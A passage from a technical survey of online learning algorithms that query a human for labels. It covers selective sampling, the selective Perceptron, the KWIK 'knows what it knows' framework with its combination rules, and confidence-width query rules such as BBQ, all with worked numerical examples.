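Regret also depends on when the human answers. In label-efficient prediction, the answer arrives after the learner has chosen an action. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies queries that reveal the best action before the learner chooses. The learner then makes no mistakes in queried rounds, while the best expert may still make some, and this offsets part of the regret from other rounds. The paper proves that with k queries, regret is at most twice the smaller of n · √(2 ln N / k) and n² · ln N / k², even if the learner gets no feedback in the other rounds. For n = 100,000 rounds, N = 100 experts and k = 10,000 queries, this bound is about 920, compared with 3,035 for label-efficient prediction. With only 1,000 queries, the new bound is no improvement.

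### The selective Perceptron

The coin in the label-efficient forecaster ignores the input, so the learner is just as likely to ask about an obvious case as about a difficult one. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proposed a rule in 2006 that takes the input into account. It is a variant of the Perceptron, a classic algorithm for linear classification. The Perceptron describes each input by a list of numbers, or features, and keeps a weight for each feature. It multiplies the features by their weights and adds up the results. The sign of this sum is the prediction, and its distance from zero is the margin. The selective version works as follows:

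1. All weights start at zero.
2. When an input arrives, the learner calculates the sum and predicts "yes" if it is positive and "no" otherwise.
3. It queries the human with probability b/(b + |margin|), where b is a number chosen in advance.
4. If it has queried and its prediction was wrong, it adds the input's features to the weights (if the right answer was "yes") or subtracts them (if it was "no"). Otherwise, the weights stay the same.

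With b = 0.5, the learner always asks when the margin is zero, asks half the time when it is 0.5, and asks 5% of the time when it is 9.5.

The ordinary Perceptron is given the correct answer for every input. If some linear rule classifies every input correctly, the Perceptron makes at most (U · X/γ)² mistakes, where X is the length of the longest input, U is the length of the rule's weight vector, and γ is the smallest margin by which the rule gets any input right. With X = U = 1 and γ = 0.1, the bound is 100 mistakes on a stream of any length. The selective Perceptron with b = X²/2 has the same bound on its expected number of mistakes, including mistakes on inputs it doesn't query.

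This is possible even though the learner skips many answers, because the proof uses a term that the standard Perceptron proof throws away. When the learner corrects a mistake, its weights move closer to those of the correct rule, and they move further when the margin of the mistaken prediction was large. In the proof, each correction counts as b + |margin| of progress. The learner sees the mistake with probability b/(b + |margin|), so a larger margin makes a correction less likely but proportionally more useful, and the expected progress per mistake is always b.

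A smaller b leads to fewer queries but more mistakes. In the same example, b = 0.05 reduces the chance of a query at a margin of 1 from 33% to 5%, but raises the mistake bound from 100 to about 300. When no linear rule is perfect, the bound also includes a term for how badly the best one fits, and the ideal b depends on facts about the stream that the learner doesn't know in advance. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues therefore also give a version that raises b with the square root of the number of corrections so far. They reason that a learner that needs many corrections is facing a hard problem and should ask more.

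There is no comparable bound on queries. The theorem gives their expected number only as the sum of the query probabilities, which depends on the margins. In the worst case, the learner asks every time. Suppose the person declines every request. All weights start at zero, so the margin is zero, and the learner predicts "no" and asks with probability 100%. The prediction is right, so the weights stay at zero and the learner asks again in every later round, even though it never makes a mistake. By comparison, CAL needs 7.5 queries on average in the running example when all the person's answers are the same.

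Even on a favourable stream, the query rate doesn't fall to zero. In the example with at most 100 mistakes, 100 corrections can't make the weight vector longer than 10, so the margin never exceeds 10 and the query probability never drops below 4.76%. Over a stream of 100,000 inputs, the learner will make at least 4,760 queries on average.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues acknowledged that their method might not save many queries, because a b that preserves the mistake bound could force the learner to query almost everything. In their tests on real text-classification data, accuracy did not drop significantly, even when b was low enough to leave a substantial fraction of the answers unseen. Large margins are common in ordinary text, so these results don't rule out streams like the one above. Other algorithms for linear rules query whenever their estimate for an input is too uncertain, instead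 of at random.

### Setting the probability from the experts' disagreement

The label-efficient forecaster has a bound on queries, but its query probability doesn't depend on how hard each input is. The selective Perceptron takes difficulty into account but has no bound on queries. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023), Castro, Hellström and van Erven looked for the lowest query probability in each round that would preserve the regret bound of a learner that sees every answer.

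In the first case, one expert is perfect. The learner runs the halving algorithm, but updates only on the answers it sees. If the minority makes up a share s of the remaining experts, the learner queries with probability 1/log₂(1/s). If all the remaining experts agree, it doesn't query.

In the earlier version space of 200 cuts from 600 to 799, a request with score 700 has s = 1/2, and the learner always asks about it. A request with score 790 has s = 5%, and the learner asks about it with probability 23%. For the same request, CAL would ask with probability 100% and the two-member committee with probability 9.5%.

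To see why 23% is enough, suppose that the ten cuts in the minority include the true one and that an adversary keeps sending requests with score 790. The learner gets each of them wrong until it happens to ask, which takes 4.3 rounds on average. The answer reduces the version space from 200 cuts to ten, which is equivalent to 4.3 halvings, so the learner still averages one halving per mistake. On any stream, the expected number of mistakes stays within the halving algorithm's bound of log₂N, which is ten for the 1,024 cuts.

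Castro and colleagues also give a version that randomizes its predictions when the vote is close. It makes at most log₄N mistakes in expectation, which is five for the 1,024 cuts, but it queries more often. For the request with score 790, the probability of a query rises to 46%.

Without a perfect expert, the learner can't discard experts after one mistake. It keeps exponential weights and divides the observed losses by the query probability, as the label-efficient forecaster does. If A is the weighted share of experts that predict "yes", it predicts "yes" with probability A and queries with probability

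q = 4A(1 − A) + η/3, or 1 if this is larger than 1.

With η = √(8 ln N / n), the expected regret is at most √(n · ln N / 2), the same as the standard bound for a learner that sees every answer. For 100,000 rounds and 100 experts, this bound is 480. The query probability is 100% when the experts are evenly split, 37% when 90% of the weight is on one side, and 4.6% when 99% is. The term η/3 sets a minimum query probability of 0.64%, so the learner still queries occasionally when the experts are unanimous.

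The number of queries depends on the stream. If the experts remain divided, the learner has to query in a large share of rounds, and the lower bound for label-efficient prediction implies that no algorithm can avoid this and still guarantee regret of order √n. Castro and colleagues prove that the learner needs fewer queries when one expert's expected loss is lower than every other expert's by at least Δ in every round. The expected number of queries is then roughly √n/Δ², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Once the learner has identified the best expert, that expert has nearly all the weight, so the query probability stays close to its minimum.

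The constants in this result are large. With 100 experts and a gap of Δ = 0.5, the proven limit for 100,000 rounds is more than 100,000 queries, so it guarantees no savings over querying every round. For 100 million rounds, the limit is about 5.1 million queries, or 5% of the stream.

Simulations suggest that the rule does much better than this. Castro and colleagues ran it on n = 50,000 random inputs between 0 and 1, with N = 225 cuts as experts. The correct cut was at 0.5, and answers were noisier for inputs closer to it. In the noisier of two settings, even the best cut was wrong on 37.5% of inputs. Averaged over 500 runs, the rule's regret was only slightly higher than that of a learner that saw every answer, and it made far fewer than 50,000 queries. Its query count grew more slowly than the number of rounds and was lower in the less noisy setting.

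This saving probably arises because neighbouring cuts agree on almost every input, so the learner can tell that they all give the same answer without knowing which is best. The theorem about clear gaps can't explain it. In the noisier setting, the best cut makes only about one fewer mistake per 100,000 inputs than its neighbours, so Δ is tiny and the bound is useless.

In these simulations, regret per round also fell with the number of queries about as quickly as theory allows for an active learner that can choose its own inputs. In the noisier setting, ten times as many answers reduce such a learner's excess error by a factor of about ten, compared with 4.6 for a passive learner. Castro and colleagues have not proved that their rule achieves this rate, and the experiment covers only cuts on a line with inputs from a fixed distribution.

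### Mistakes that nobody notices

All these guarantees limit the total number of mistakes, usually on average, but don't identify which predictions will be wrong. The learner also won't discover most of its mistakes. Suppose it queries with a fixed probability of 1%, and a new type of request arrives 50 times on which it is always wrong. The human has a 60% chance of seeing none of the 50. The selective Perceptron is least likely to query the mistakes it makes most confidently. With b = 0.5 and a margin of 10, it has a 95% chance of not querying such a mistake.

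The bounds also assume that no mistake has a loss of more than 1. If some mistakes are much worse than others, the worst has to be given a loss of 1, and regret is measured in units of that loss. If the worst mistake is wrongly releasing a large payment, a bound of 3,035 permits a loss equal to 3,035 such payments. Lowering the bound takes many more queries, and even a learner that queries in every round gets the answer only after it has acted.

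*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes random queries only one part of its algorithm for settings where some errors are irreparable. The learner also asks for help before it acts whenever a situation is too unlike those it has already met.

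## Answering only when sure: the KWIK contract and its basic algorithms

The KWIK contract is designed to prevent the unnoticed mistakes that a learner makes when it queries at random. It requires every prediction to be accurate, so a person can act on any prediction without checking it.

### The definition

Li and colleagues describe a run as a series of exchanges between the learner and an environment, which supplies the inputs. Both know the hypothesis class H and two numbers: ε, the largest error allowed in a prediction, and δ, the largest acceptable probability of a failed run. The run goes as follows:

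1. The environment picks a target function h* from H, without telling the learner which one.
2. The environment picks an input x and shows it to the learner.
3. The learner outputs a prediction ŷ or the symbol ⊥, which means "I don't know".
4. If the learner made a prediction, it must be within ε of the correct output y = h*(x). A single prediction outside this range makes the whole run a failure.
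5. If the learner output ⊥, it observes the answer, possibly with some noise.
6. The run continues from step 2 with a new input.

An algorithm is a KWIK algorithm for H if, whatever the environment does, the probability of a failed run is at most δ and the number of ⊥s in a run is at most **B(ε, δ)**, the KWIK bound. Ideally, B is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H, such as the number of features.

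Either condition would be trivial to meet without the other, because a learner could avoid errors by always outputting ⊥, or avoid outputting ⊥ by always guessing.

The accuracy ε matters only when the outputs are numbers, because a yes-or-no prediction is either right or wrong. If the learner predicts repair bills and ε is 5 euros, a prediction of 103 euros for a bill of 100 counts as accurate.

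The failure probability δ covers the whole run, however long it is. If a learner had a separate 5% chance of error on each prediction, it would make 100 predictions without an error only 0.6% of the time. A KWIK learner with δ = 5% completes the entire run without an error at least 95% of the time, even if it makes a million predictions. The definition allows for failure mainly because noisy answers can mislead any learner by chance. With noise-free answers, the basic algorithms below never fail.

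Like a mistake bound, the KWIK bound doesn't limit when the ⊥s occur, so a long period without queries doesn't show that the learner has finished learning.

The definition allows three kinds of answer in step 5. The learner may see y exactly, y plus a random error that averages zero, or, when y is a probability, a "yes" with probability y and a "no" otherwise. In the last case, the learner has to predict the probability, not the next answer. If a person approves a certain type of request 40% of the time, the correct prediction is 40%.

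The environment has to pick its target from H, so the setting is realizable. Li and colleagues add that the limit on ⊥s should hold even if the target lies outside H, although the predictions may then be wrong. This requirement matters when several learners run side by side and most of them are working with the wrong class.

The idea of refusing to answer is older than KWIK. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, cite 1988 work on "reliable learning", in which an algorithm also had to say "I don't know" instead of making a mistake. In their own version of KWIK, the learner finds out the correct answer after every round, even when it made a prediction. If the answers are noise-free, a learner that is never wrong gains nothing from this extra feedback, because it predicts only when earlier answers already determine the correct one.

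### A learner that decides what it sees next

Li and colleagues wanted a guarantee for programs whose actions affect their later inputs. If the guarantee holds for every possible stream of inputs, nobody has to work out how the program's actions affect them.

Their example is a program that travels repeatedly through a small network from a start to a goal. Each connection has a list of three numbers, which the program knows. The cost of a connection is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights w = [1, 2, 0] that the program doesn't know. A connection labelled [1, 1, 1] therefore costs 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and the program finds this out only by crossing it. Three paths lead to the goal, and the program should take any but the cheapest as few times as possible.

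All three paths share four connections labelled [1, 1, 1], which cost 12 in total. They differ in the rest:

| Path | Other connections | True cost | Cost with guessed weights [1, 1, 1] | Cost the data determine after one trip on the middle path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] twice | 12 | 14 | Unknown |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 | 14 |

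(The paper first gives the cost of the bottom path as 15, but its own calculation leads to 14.)

Suppose the program begins with the middle path because it has the fewest connections. It learns that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. The weights [1, 1, 1] fit both observations perfectly, so an ordinary learner could naturally choose them. With these weights, the top path appears to cost 14, so the program takes the middle path again. The costs it observes match its predictions, so it never revises the weights and always takes the path that costs 13 instead of the one that costs 12.

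More data of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would a test of the learner's accuracy, because the guessed weights make no errors on the connections the program crosses. They are wrong only about a path that they lead the program to avoid.

A KWIK learner instead works out which costs follow from the data. The label [0, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0], so a connection with that label must cost 3 − 1 = 2, whatever the weights are. A connection labelled [0, 0, 0] must cost nothing. The bottom path therefore costs exactly 14, and the program can reject it without trying it.

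No combination of the observed labels, however, produces the label [0, 0, 1]. The true weights [1, 2, 0] and the guessed weights [1, 1, 1] both fit the data, but they give this connection a cost of 0 and 1 respectively, so the learner outputs ⊥. The program then provisionally assumes that the unknown cost is zero, which gives the top path the lowest estimated cost, and tries that path on its second trip. It finds that the cost is zero, so it can now calculate all three weights, and it stays on the top path from then on.

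The KWIK learner only reports which costs are unknown. Treating an unknown cost as zero is a separate rule for encouraging exploration, and it makes sense only if trying an unfamiliar path can't do lasting harm. If it could, the program might send the same ⊥ to a human instead.

The learner in this example works for any linear function of d features when the answers are noise-free. It stores each input it has asked about and the answer. If a new input is a linear combination of the stored inputs, the learner outputs the same combination of their answers. Otherwise it outputs ⊥ and stores the new input and its answer. Each ⊥ adds an input that is linearly independent of the others, and a d-dimensional space contains at most d such inputs. The KWIK bound is therefore d, even though the class contains infinitely many functions. In the navigation problem, every trip either follows a cheapest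 path or reveals the cost of a new independent label, so the program takes a worse path at most three times.

### Memorization and enumeration

In 2008, Li and colleagues knew of no general measure, comparable to the VC dimension, for deriving the KWIK bound of a class. They left finding one as an open problem and collected examples of classes that a KWIK algorithm can learn.

The simplest algorithm is memorization. The learner stores every answer it receives and outputs ⊥ only for inputs it hasn't seen. Its KWIK bound is |X|, the number of possible inputs. Memorization works for any hypothesis class if the number of inputs is finite and the answers are noise-free. But it never generalizes, so each answer helps only if the same input comes back.

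The enumeration algorithm uses the hypothesis class H and follows CAL's query rule, outputting ⊥ whenever hypotheses in the version space disagree on the current input. The answer to each ⊥ removes at least one hypothesis and never the true one, so the KWIK bound is |H| − 1.

To compare the two algorithms, Li and colleagues use the example of a bar with n regular patrons. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who either of them is, and wants to predict whether there will be a fight on a given evening based on which patrons are present.

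With ten patrons, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groups, so the memorization bound is 1,024. There are only 10 × 9 = 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the enumeration bound is 89. With 20 patrons, the bounds are 1,048,576 and 379.

Suppose five of the ten patrons are in the bar on the first evening. A fight breaks out only if the instigator is among them and the peacemaker stayed away. This is true of 25 of the 90 assignments, so the learner outputs ⊥. If there is a fight, 25 assignments remain, and if there isn't, 65 remain. When the bar is empty or all ten patrons are present, no assignment leads to a fight, so the enumeration learner can predict a quiet evening before receiving any answers.

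The bound of 89 is also somewhat loose. When a single patron is present, nine assignments predict a fight and the rest predict none. Any other group on which the assignments disagree splits them at least as evenly, so the first answer removes at least nine assignments, and the learner can output ⊥ at most 81 times in total.

### The worst case for 1,024 cuts

Suppose the true cut in the running example is 0, so the person approves every request, and the requests arrive in order from highest score to lowest.

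The first request has a score of 1,023. All cuts from 0 to 1,022 would approve it, but a cut of 1,023 would decline it, so the enumeration learner has to query. The person approves the request, which removes only the cut of 1,023. The next request has a score of 1,022, and only the cut of 1,022 would now decline it. The learner queries again and removes that cut. This continues down to a score of 1, and the learner makes 1,023 queries, the most that the enumeration bound allows. Memorization would make as many, so knowing that the person uses a cut has not reduced the number of queries.

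No other KWIK learner can avoid this. At each score s, the answers so far are the same whether the true cut is 0 or s, so a learner that predicts "approve" will be wrong if the cut is s. It can take this risk with probability at most δ. With δ = 5%, it could guess "approve" on about one request in 20 and would still have to query on nearly all the others.

Sayedi and colleagues show that the bound |H| − 1 is unavoidable for a class if every group of two or more hypotheses contains one that differs from all the others on some input. The environment can then choose that input and make the majority right, so that each query removes only one hypothesis. Their example is the class of intervals from 0 to a, which are the cuts of the running example with "yes" and "no" swapped.

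When the requests arrive in random order with all scores equally common, the same query rule needs an average of 7.5 queries for the same cut, compared with 1,023 in the bad order. The difference comes entirely from the order of the inputs. Sorting a queue from the highest score to the lowest produces the bad order. With a cut of 700, a sorted queue leads to 324 queries, one for each score from 1,023 down to 700, compared with an average of 13.5 in random order.

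### Distance to an unknown point

Some infinite classes have a small KWIK bound even though their functions aren't linear. Li and colleagues give the example of an unknown point c in the plane. Each input is another point, and the learner has to predict its distance from c.

Suppose c is (3, 4). The first input is (0, 0), and the learner outputs ⊥ and sees the answer 5, so c must lie on a circle of radius 5 around (0, 0). The second input is (6, 0), and the answer is again 5, so c must also lie on a circle of radius 5 around (6, 0). The two circles cross at (3, 4) and (3, −4), so c must be one of these points.

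The learner doesn't know which candidate is c, but it can already answer some questions. The point (10, 0) is 8.06 away from both candidates, so it can predict 8.06. It can also predict the distance from any other point on the line through the first two inputs, because the candidates are mirror images across that line. But the point (0, 8) is 5 away from one candidate and 12.4 away from the other. The learner outputs ⊥ for the third time, sees the answer 5, and knows that c is (3, 4).

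The KWIK bound is therefore 3 in the plane and d + 1 in d dimensions. If all the inputs lie on one line, the learner may never find out where c is, but it can still predict every distance it has to predict.

### When answers are noisy: the coin learner

All the algorithms so far assume that answers contain no noise. The simplest problem with noise has a single, repeated input and a yes-or-no answer that varies at random. Li and colleagues describe it as learning the probability p that a biased coin comes up heads. Here p could also be the probability that a person approves a certain type of request.

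If the person could simply state p, the learner would need a single query. Instead, it has to output ⊥ many times and use the share of "yes" answers as its estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, says that after T independent answers, the chance that the estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Tε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for T gives the KWIK bound:

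**B(ε, δ) = (1/(2ε²)) · ln(2/δ)**

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 50 × ln 40 = 184.4, so the learner makes 185 queries. If the person approves 74 of these requests, the learner predicts 40% from then on, and it can be 95% confident that the true rate is between 30% and 50%. A single 5% allowance for error is enough for a run of any length because the estimate no longer changes, so the later predictions are either all accurate or all inaccurate.

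Accuracy costs much more than confidence:

| Accuracy ε | Failure probability δ | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 185 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 381 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 738 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 18,445 |

The coin learner can average out the noise because it sees the same input every time, but in other problems an input may never repeat. Noise would then be a problem for the linear learner from the navigation example, because it calculates some costs by adding and subtracting others, and the errors would accumulate. Li and colleagues also left open whether there is a general way to adapt a noise-free KWIK algorithm to noisy answers. They knew of an existing method for noisy linear functions, with a much larger bound, but of none for the distance problem.

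### Combining learners

Li and colleagues also show how to combine k simple KWIK learners into one for a more complicated class. In the table, Bᵢ is the KWIK bound of the i-th simple learner, and the sums run over all k.

| Rule | When it applies | KWIK bound |
|---|---|---|
| Union | The target is in one of k classes, and answers are noise-free | (k − 1) + Σ Bᵢ(ε, δ) |
| Input partition | There are k separate kinds of input, each with its own class | Σ Bᵢ(ε, δ/k) |
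| Cross-product | Inputs and outputs have k parts, each with its own class | Σ Bᵢ(ε, δ/k) |
| Noisy union | The target is in one of k classes, and answers are noisy "yes"s and "no"s | of order (k/ε²) · ln(k/δ), plus Σ Bᵢ(ε/4, δ/(k + 1)) |

**Union.** The combined learner shows each input to all k learners. If they all make the same prediction, it outputs that prediction. If any learner outputs ⊥ or two predictions differ, it outputs ⊥ and gets the correct answer. It passes the answer to the learners that output ⊥ and permanently removes any learner whose prediction was wrong.

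Suppose the outputs are either distances from an unknown point on a line, |x − c|, or values of a straight-line function, mx + b. Each class has a KWIK bound of 2. The first input is 2 and its answer is 2. The second input is 8 and its answer is 4. The learners for both classes output ⊥ on both inputs. The distance learner can now calculate that c = 4, and the straight-line learner that m = 1/3 and b = 4/3. The third input is 1. The distance learner predicts 3 and the straight-line learner predicts 5/3, so the combined learner outputs ⊥ again. The answer is 3, which eliminates the straight-line learner.

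The bound adds up the two possible causes of a ⊥. The first is that one of the k learners outputs ⊥, which happens at most Σ Bᵢ times. The second is that two predictions differ, in which case at least one learner is wrong and drops out. This happens at most k − 1 times, because the learner with the right class always stays. (The published formula mistakenly has 1 − k here, but the paper's own argument gives k − 1.) In the example, the bound is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, but three ⊥s were enough because the first two answers served both learners.

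A KWIK bound should hold even for a target outside the class, because all but one of the k learners in a union may be working with the wrong class. If one of those learners output ⊥ without limit, the combined learner would never stop querying.

**Input partition.** If inputs come in k separate kinds, a combined learner can use a separate learner for each kind. It passes each input to the learner for that kind and outputs whatever that learner outputs, so its total number of ⊥s is the sum of theirs. Memorization is the extreme case, with a separate learner for every input and a bound of one ⊥ for each.

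The failure probabilities add up as well. Suppose there are 20 types of request, each with its own approval rate, and the learner has to predict these rates with ε = 0.1. With 185 queries per type, each estimate may be wrong with a probability of up to 5%. If that probability were 5% for every type and the errors were independent, at least one estimate would be wrong in 64% of runs. To keep the overall failure probability at or below δ = 5%, each coin learner has to limit its own to δ/20 = 0.25%. This takes 335 queries per type, or 6,700 in total instead of 3,700. Li and colleagues note that most of the efficient algorithms in reinforcement learning estimate the behaviour of their environment this way, with one coin learner for each possible transition.

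**Cross-product.** Each input has k parts, and the algorithm must predict an output for every part at once, using a separate learner for each. It outputs ⊥ if any of the k learners does, even if the others make predictions. The total number of ⊥s is still at most the sum of the learners' individual bounds, because each ⊥ counts toward at least one learner's bound.

Suppose each request has two scores, and the person decides on each one separately, with its own cut. There are 1,024² pairs of cuts, so enumeration has a bound of 1,048,575 queries. The cross-product of two cut learners has a bound of 1,023 + 1,023 = 2,046. The two methods would make the same queries in this case, and the only difference is that the cross-product rule gives a much tighter bound.

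**Noisy union.** With noisy answers, the union rule can't remove a learner after one wrong prediction. Suppose one learner predicts an approval rate of 30% and another predicts 70%, and the true rate is 30%. In three cases out of ten, the person approves the request, and the answer makes the wrong learner look better. The combined learner has to collect evidence over many disagreements. For two classes, it runs both learners with the stricter accuracy ε/4 and failure probability δ/3, and handles each input as follows:

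1. If either learner outputs ⊥, it outputs ⊥ and passes the answer to the learners that need it.
2. If both make predictions that differ by at most ε, it outputs their average.
3. If the predictions differ by more than ε, it outputs ⊥ and adds the squared error of each prediction to a running total for that learner.
4. After (8/ε²) · ln(3/δ) such disagreements, it removes the learner with the larger total.

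The average in step 2 is accurate enough because the right learner's prediction is within ε/4 of the truth and the average is within ε/2 of that prediction, so the error is at most 3ε/4. Step 4 fails with probability at most δ/3, and adding the two learners' own failure probabilities brings the total to at most δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs up to 3,276 disagreements to eliminate one of the two classes, compared with one when there is no noise. The number is this high mostly because the bound allows for predictions that differ by barely more than ε. By the same inequality, 205 disagreements would be enough if the predictions always differed by 40 percentage points.

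For k classes, where k is greater than two, Li and colleagues compare the learners in pairs. There are about k²/2 pairs, but a more careful analysis gives a bound that grows only as k · ln k.

These numbers are large, but the noisy union can still save many queries. Suppose each request has 20 yes-or-no features, and the approval rate depends on just one of them, but nobody knows which. An input partition would need a coin learner for each of the 1,048,576 combinations of features. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, each coin learner takes 878 queries, for a total of about 920 million. The noisy union runs 20 learners, one for each feature, and each needs only two coin learners. Their bounds add up to about 238,000 queries, plus about 12,000 for disagreements if constants are ignored. The actual total would probably be much lower, because one answer can serve all 20 learners. Li and colleagues add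 a cross-product to this arrangement to get a learner that discovers which parts of an environment depend on which others while it estimates the probabilities.

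## Querying when the estimate is too uncertain

When answers are noisy and inputs rarely repeat, the learner has to combine answers about different inputs and judge how accurate the result is for the current input. For linear functions, a short formula measures this accuracy, and several rules for when to query are based on it.

### Ridge regression and the confidence width

Suppose each request is a vector x of d features, scaled to have length at most 1. The person answers +1 (approve) or −1 (decline), and the average answer is u · x, a weighted sum of the features with weights u that the learner doesn't know. The person therefore approves a fraction (1 + u · x)/2 of such requests, which is 80% when u · x is 0.6 and half when it is 0. The sign of u · x gives the more likely answer, and its distance from zero is the true margin. The setting is realizable, meaning that one linear function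 gives every approval rate correctly, although no rule can predict every individual answer.

Ridge regression is a standard way to estimate u. It picks the weights w that minimize the squared errors on the queried inputs plus the squared length of w. The second term keeps the weights small while there is little data. The solution is

w = A⁻¹ · (the sum of y · x over all queried inputs),

where y is the person's answer and A is the identity matrix plus the sum of x xᵀ over the queried inputs. The matrix A therefore records which directions the learner has asked about, and how often.

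Suppose there are two features and u = (0.6, −0.4), so the person approves 80% of requests of the form (1, 0) and 30% of the form (0, 1). The learner has asked about (1, 0) eight times and received six approvals and two refusals. The answers add up to 4 and the first entry of A is 1 + 8 = 9, so the first weight is 4/9 = 0.44. This corresponds to an approval rate of 72%, compared with 75% from a plain average. The second weight is still 0 because the learner has no data about it.

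The accuracy of the estimate at an input x depends on **√(xᵀA⁻¹x)**. Multiplied by a safety factor that depends on δ, this number limits how far the estimate can be from the truth, and the product is the confidence width. Leaving out the safety factor, the widths in the example are:

| Input | Before any query | After 8 queries about (1, 0) | After 3 more about (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
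| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.82 | 0.45 |

After the first eight queries, for instance, A has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, so the width at (0.6, 0.8) is √(0.6²/9 + 0.8²/1) = 0.82. In a familiar direction, the width shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of queries, but in an unfamiliar direction it doesn't shrink at all. The learner never asks about (0.6, 0.8), but the width there falls by more than half because that input is a mixture of the other two inputs.

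The noise-free linear learner from the navigation example used a cruder version of this distinction, treating the output for each input as either fully determined by earlier examples or unknown.

### Asking whenever the width is large

The simplest rule is to query whenever the width exceeds a threshold τ. This limits the number of queries on any stream. The determinant of A starts at 1, and each query multiplies it by more than 1 + τ². But after N queries in d dimensions, the determinant can't exceed (1 + N/d)^d, so only a limited number of inputs can have widths above τ.

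With two features and a threshold of 0.1, the limit is about 1,300 queries. If only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) arrive, the learner asks about each 99 times and then stops. An adversary can make it ask more often by sending inputs that lie almost entirely along a familiar direction, since each answer then adds little information about the unfamiliar direction.

Strehl and Littman used the idea in 2008 to build a KWIK learner for noisy linear functions. As Li and colleagues describe it, the learner outputs ⊥ unless it has enough earlier samples close to the current input and those samples are suitable for a least-squares estimate. Its KWIK bound is Õ(d³/ε⁴), where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. For ten features and ε = 0.1, d³/ε⁴ is 10 million, compared with a bound of ten when answers are noise-free. Halving ε multiplies d³/ε⁴ by 16.

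In *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012, first published in 2009), Walsh and Littman gave a simpler algorithm that needs fewer samples and less computing time. They used it to learn parts of the compact models that some reinforcement learning programs rely on.

Selective sampling produced a much lower bound in the same year. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Orabona (2009), in *Robust Bounds for Classification via Selective Sampling*, introduced BBQ, short for "Bound on Bias Query". When the t-th input x arrives, the learner does the following:

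1. It predicts "approve" if w · x is positive and "decline" otherwise.
2. It calculates r, the squared width at x, with x itself already counted in A.
3. If r is greater than t^(−κ), it queries the person and updates w and A.

The parameter κ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the threshold falls. With κ = 1/2, the threshold on r is 0.1 for the 100th input and 0.001 for the millionth. Over T rounds, the learner makes at most on the order of d · T^κ · ln T queries.

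Regret here means extra mistakes compared with a rule that always predicts the more likely answer. Suppose there are ten features and a million requests, and the person gives the same answer at least 75% of the time for each kind of request. With κ = 1/2, the proof limits queries to about 91,200 and regret to about 14,700. Lowering κ to 1/3 reduces the query limit to about 6,500 but raises the regret limit to about 931,000, which is too high to be useful for a million requests.

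A second version, Parametric BBQ, takes ε and δ as inputs. Before each prediction, the learner adds up the possible error from two sources, the bias from keeping the weights small and the noise in the person's answers. If the total could exceed ε, it queries. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate it makes without a query is within ε of u · x. It makes on the order of d/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues state a matching lower bound. For ten features and ε = 0.1, d/ε² is 1,000, compared with 10 million from Strehl and Littman's expression.

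The learner couldn't achieve this by making all its queries at the start, because an adversary could send uninformative inputs then and save the unfamiliar ones for later.

The constants and logarithms matter in practice. With two features, δ = 5% and ε = 0.2 (an error of at most ten percentage points in the approval rate), the proven limit is about 39,500 queries in a million rounds and only about 56,700 in a billion. These limits are also pessimistic. In a simulation with 10,000 random two-dimensional inputs, the largest error stayed well below ε, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues called the algorithm "dramatically underconfident". For their other experiments, they used a looser query rule that has no formal guarantee.

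### How close BBQ comes to the KWIK contract

Parametric BBQ largely answers a question that Li and colleagues left open in 2008, whether selective sampling algorithms could be made to satisfy the KWIK conditions. If the learner outputs ⊥ wherever it would have queried, all its remaining estimates are accurate with probability at least 1 − δ. KWIK also requires the limit on ⊥s to hold even if the person's answers follow no linear function. Parametric BBQ meets this requirement because its decisions to query depend only on the inputs.

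But the query limit grows with the logarithm of T, so no fixed number B(ε, δ) covers runs of every length. More seriously, the accuracy guarantee assumes an oblivious adversary, one that fixes the whole stream of inputs in advance. KWIK learning was meant for programs whose next input depends on their last action, and therefore on the answers they have received. The query limit still holds for such a program, but the proof of accuracy doesn't. Strehl and Littman's algorithm does cover adaptive inputs, but its query bound is much higher.

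### Asking only when the answer could go either way

A yes-or-no answer doesn't require an accurate approval rate. The learner only needs to know whether the value it is estimating is above zero, which would make "approve" the more likely answer. If the estimate is 0.6 and the confidence width is 0.3, the true value lies between 0.3 and 0.9, so "approve" is more likely. If the estimate is 0.1 with the same width, the true value could be positive or negative, so only this request is worth a query.

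Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan (2012), in *Selective Sampling and Active Learning from Single and Multiple Teachers*, analyse this rule for one person and extend it to several. The learner queries only if the margin |w · x| is at most θ, where

θ² = xᵀA⁻¹x · (1 + 4R + 36 ln(t/δ)).

R is the sum of the squared widths r at all earlier queries, and it grows logarithmically. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction the learner makes without a query (from the third round on) has the right sign, even if an adversary chooses each input based on everything so far.

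The safety factor in this formula is large, about 20 after 1,000 rounds with δ = 5%. Suppose all requests are identical, the person approves 80% of them, and the learner's estimate has settled at the correct value of 0.6. The learner still queries roughly the first 1,070 requests, and about 1,760 of the first million.

How well the rule works depends on how many inputs lie near the boundary between the two answers. Let T_ε be the number of inputs whose true margin is at most ε. For any ε, Dekel and colleagues prove that

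- regret is at most **ε · T_ε**, plus a term of order (d · ln T + ln(T/δ))/ε;
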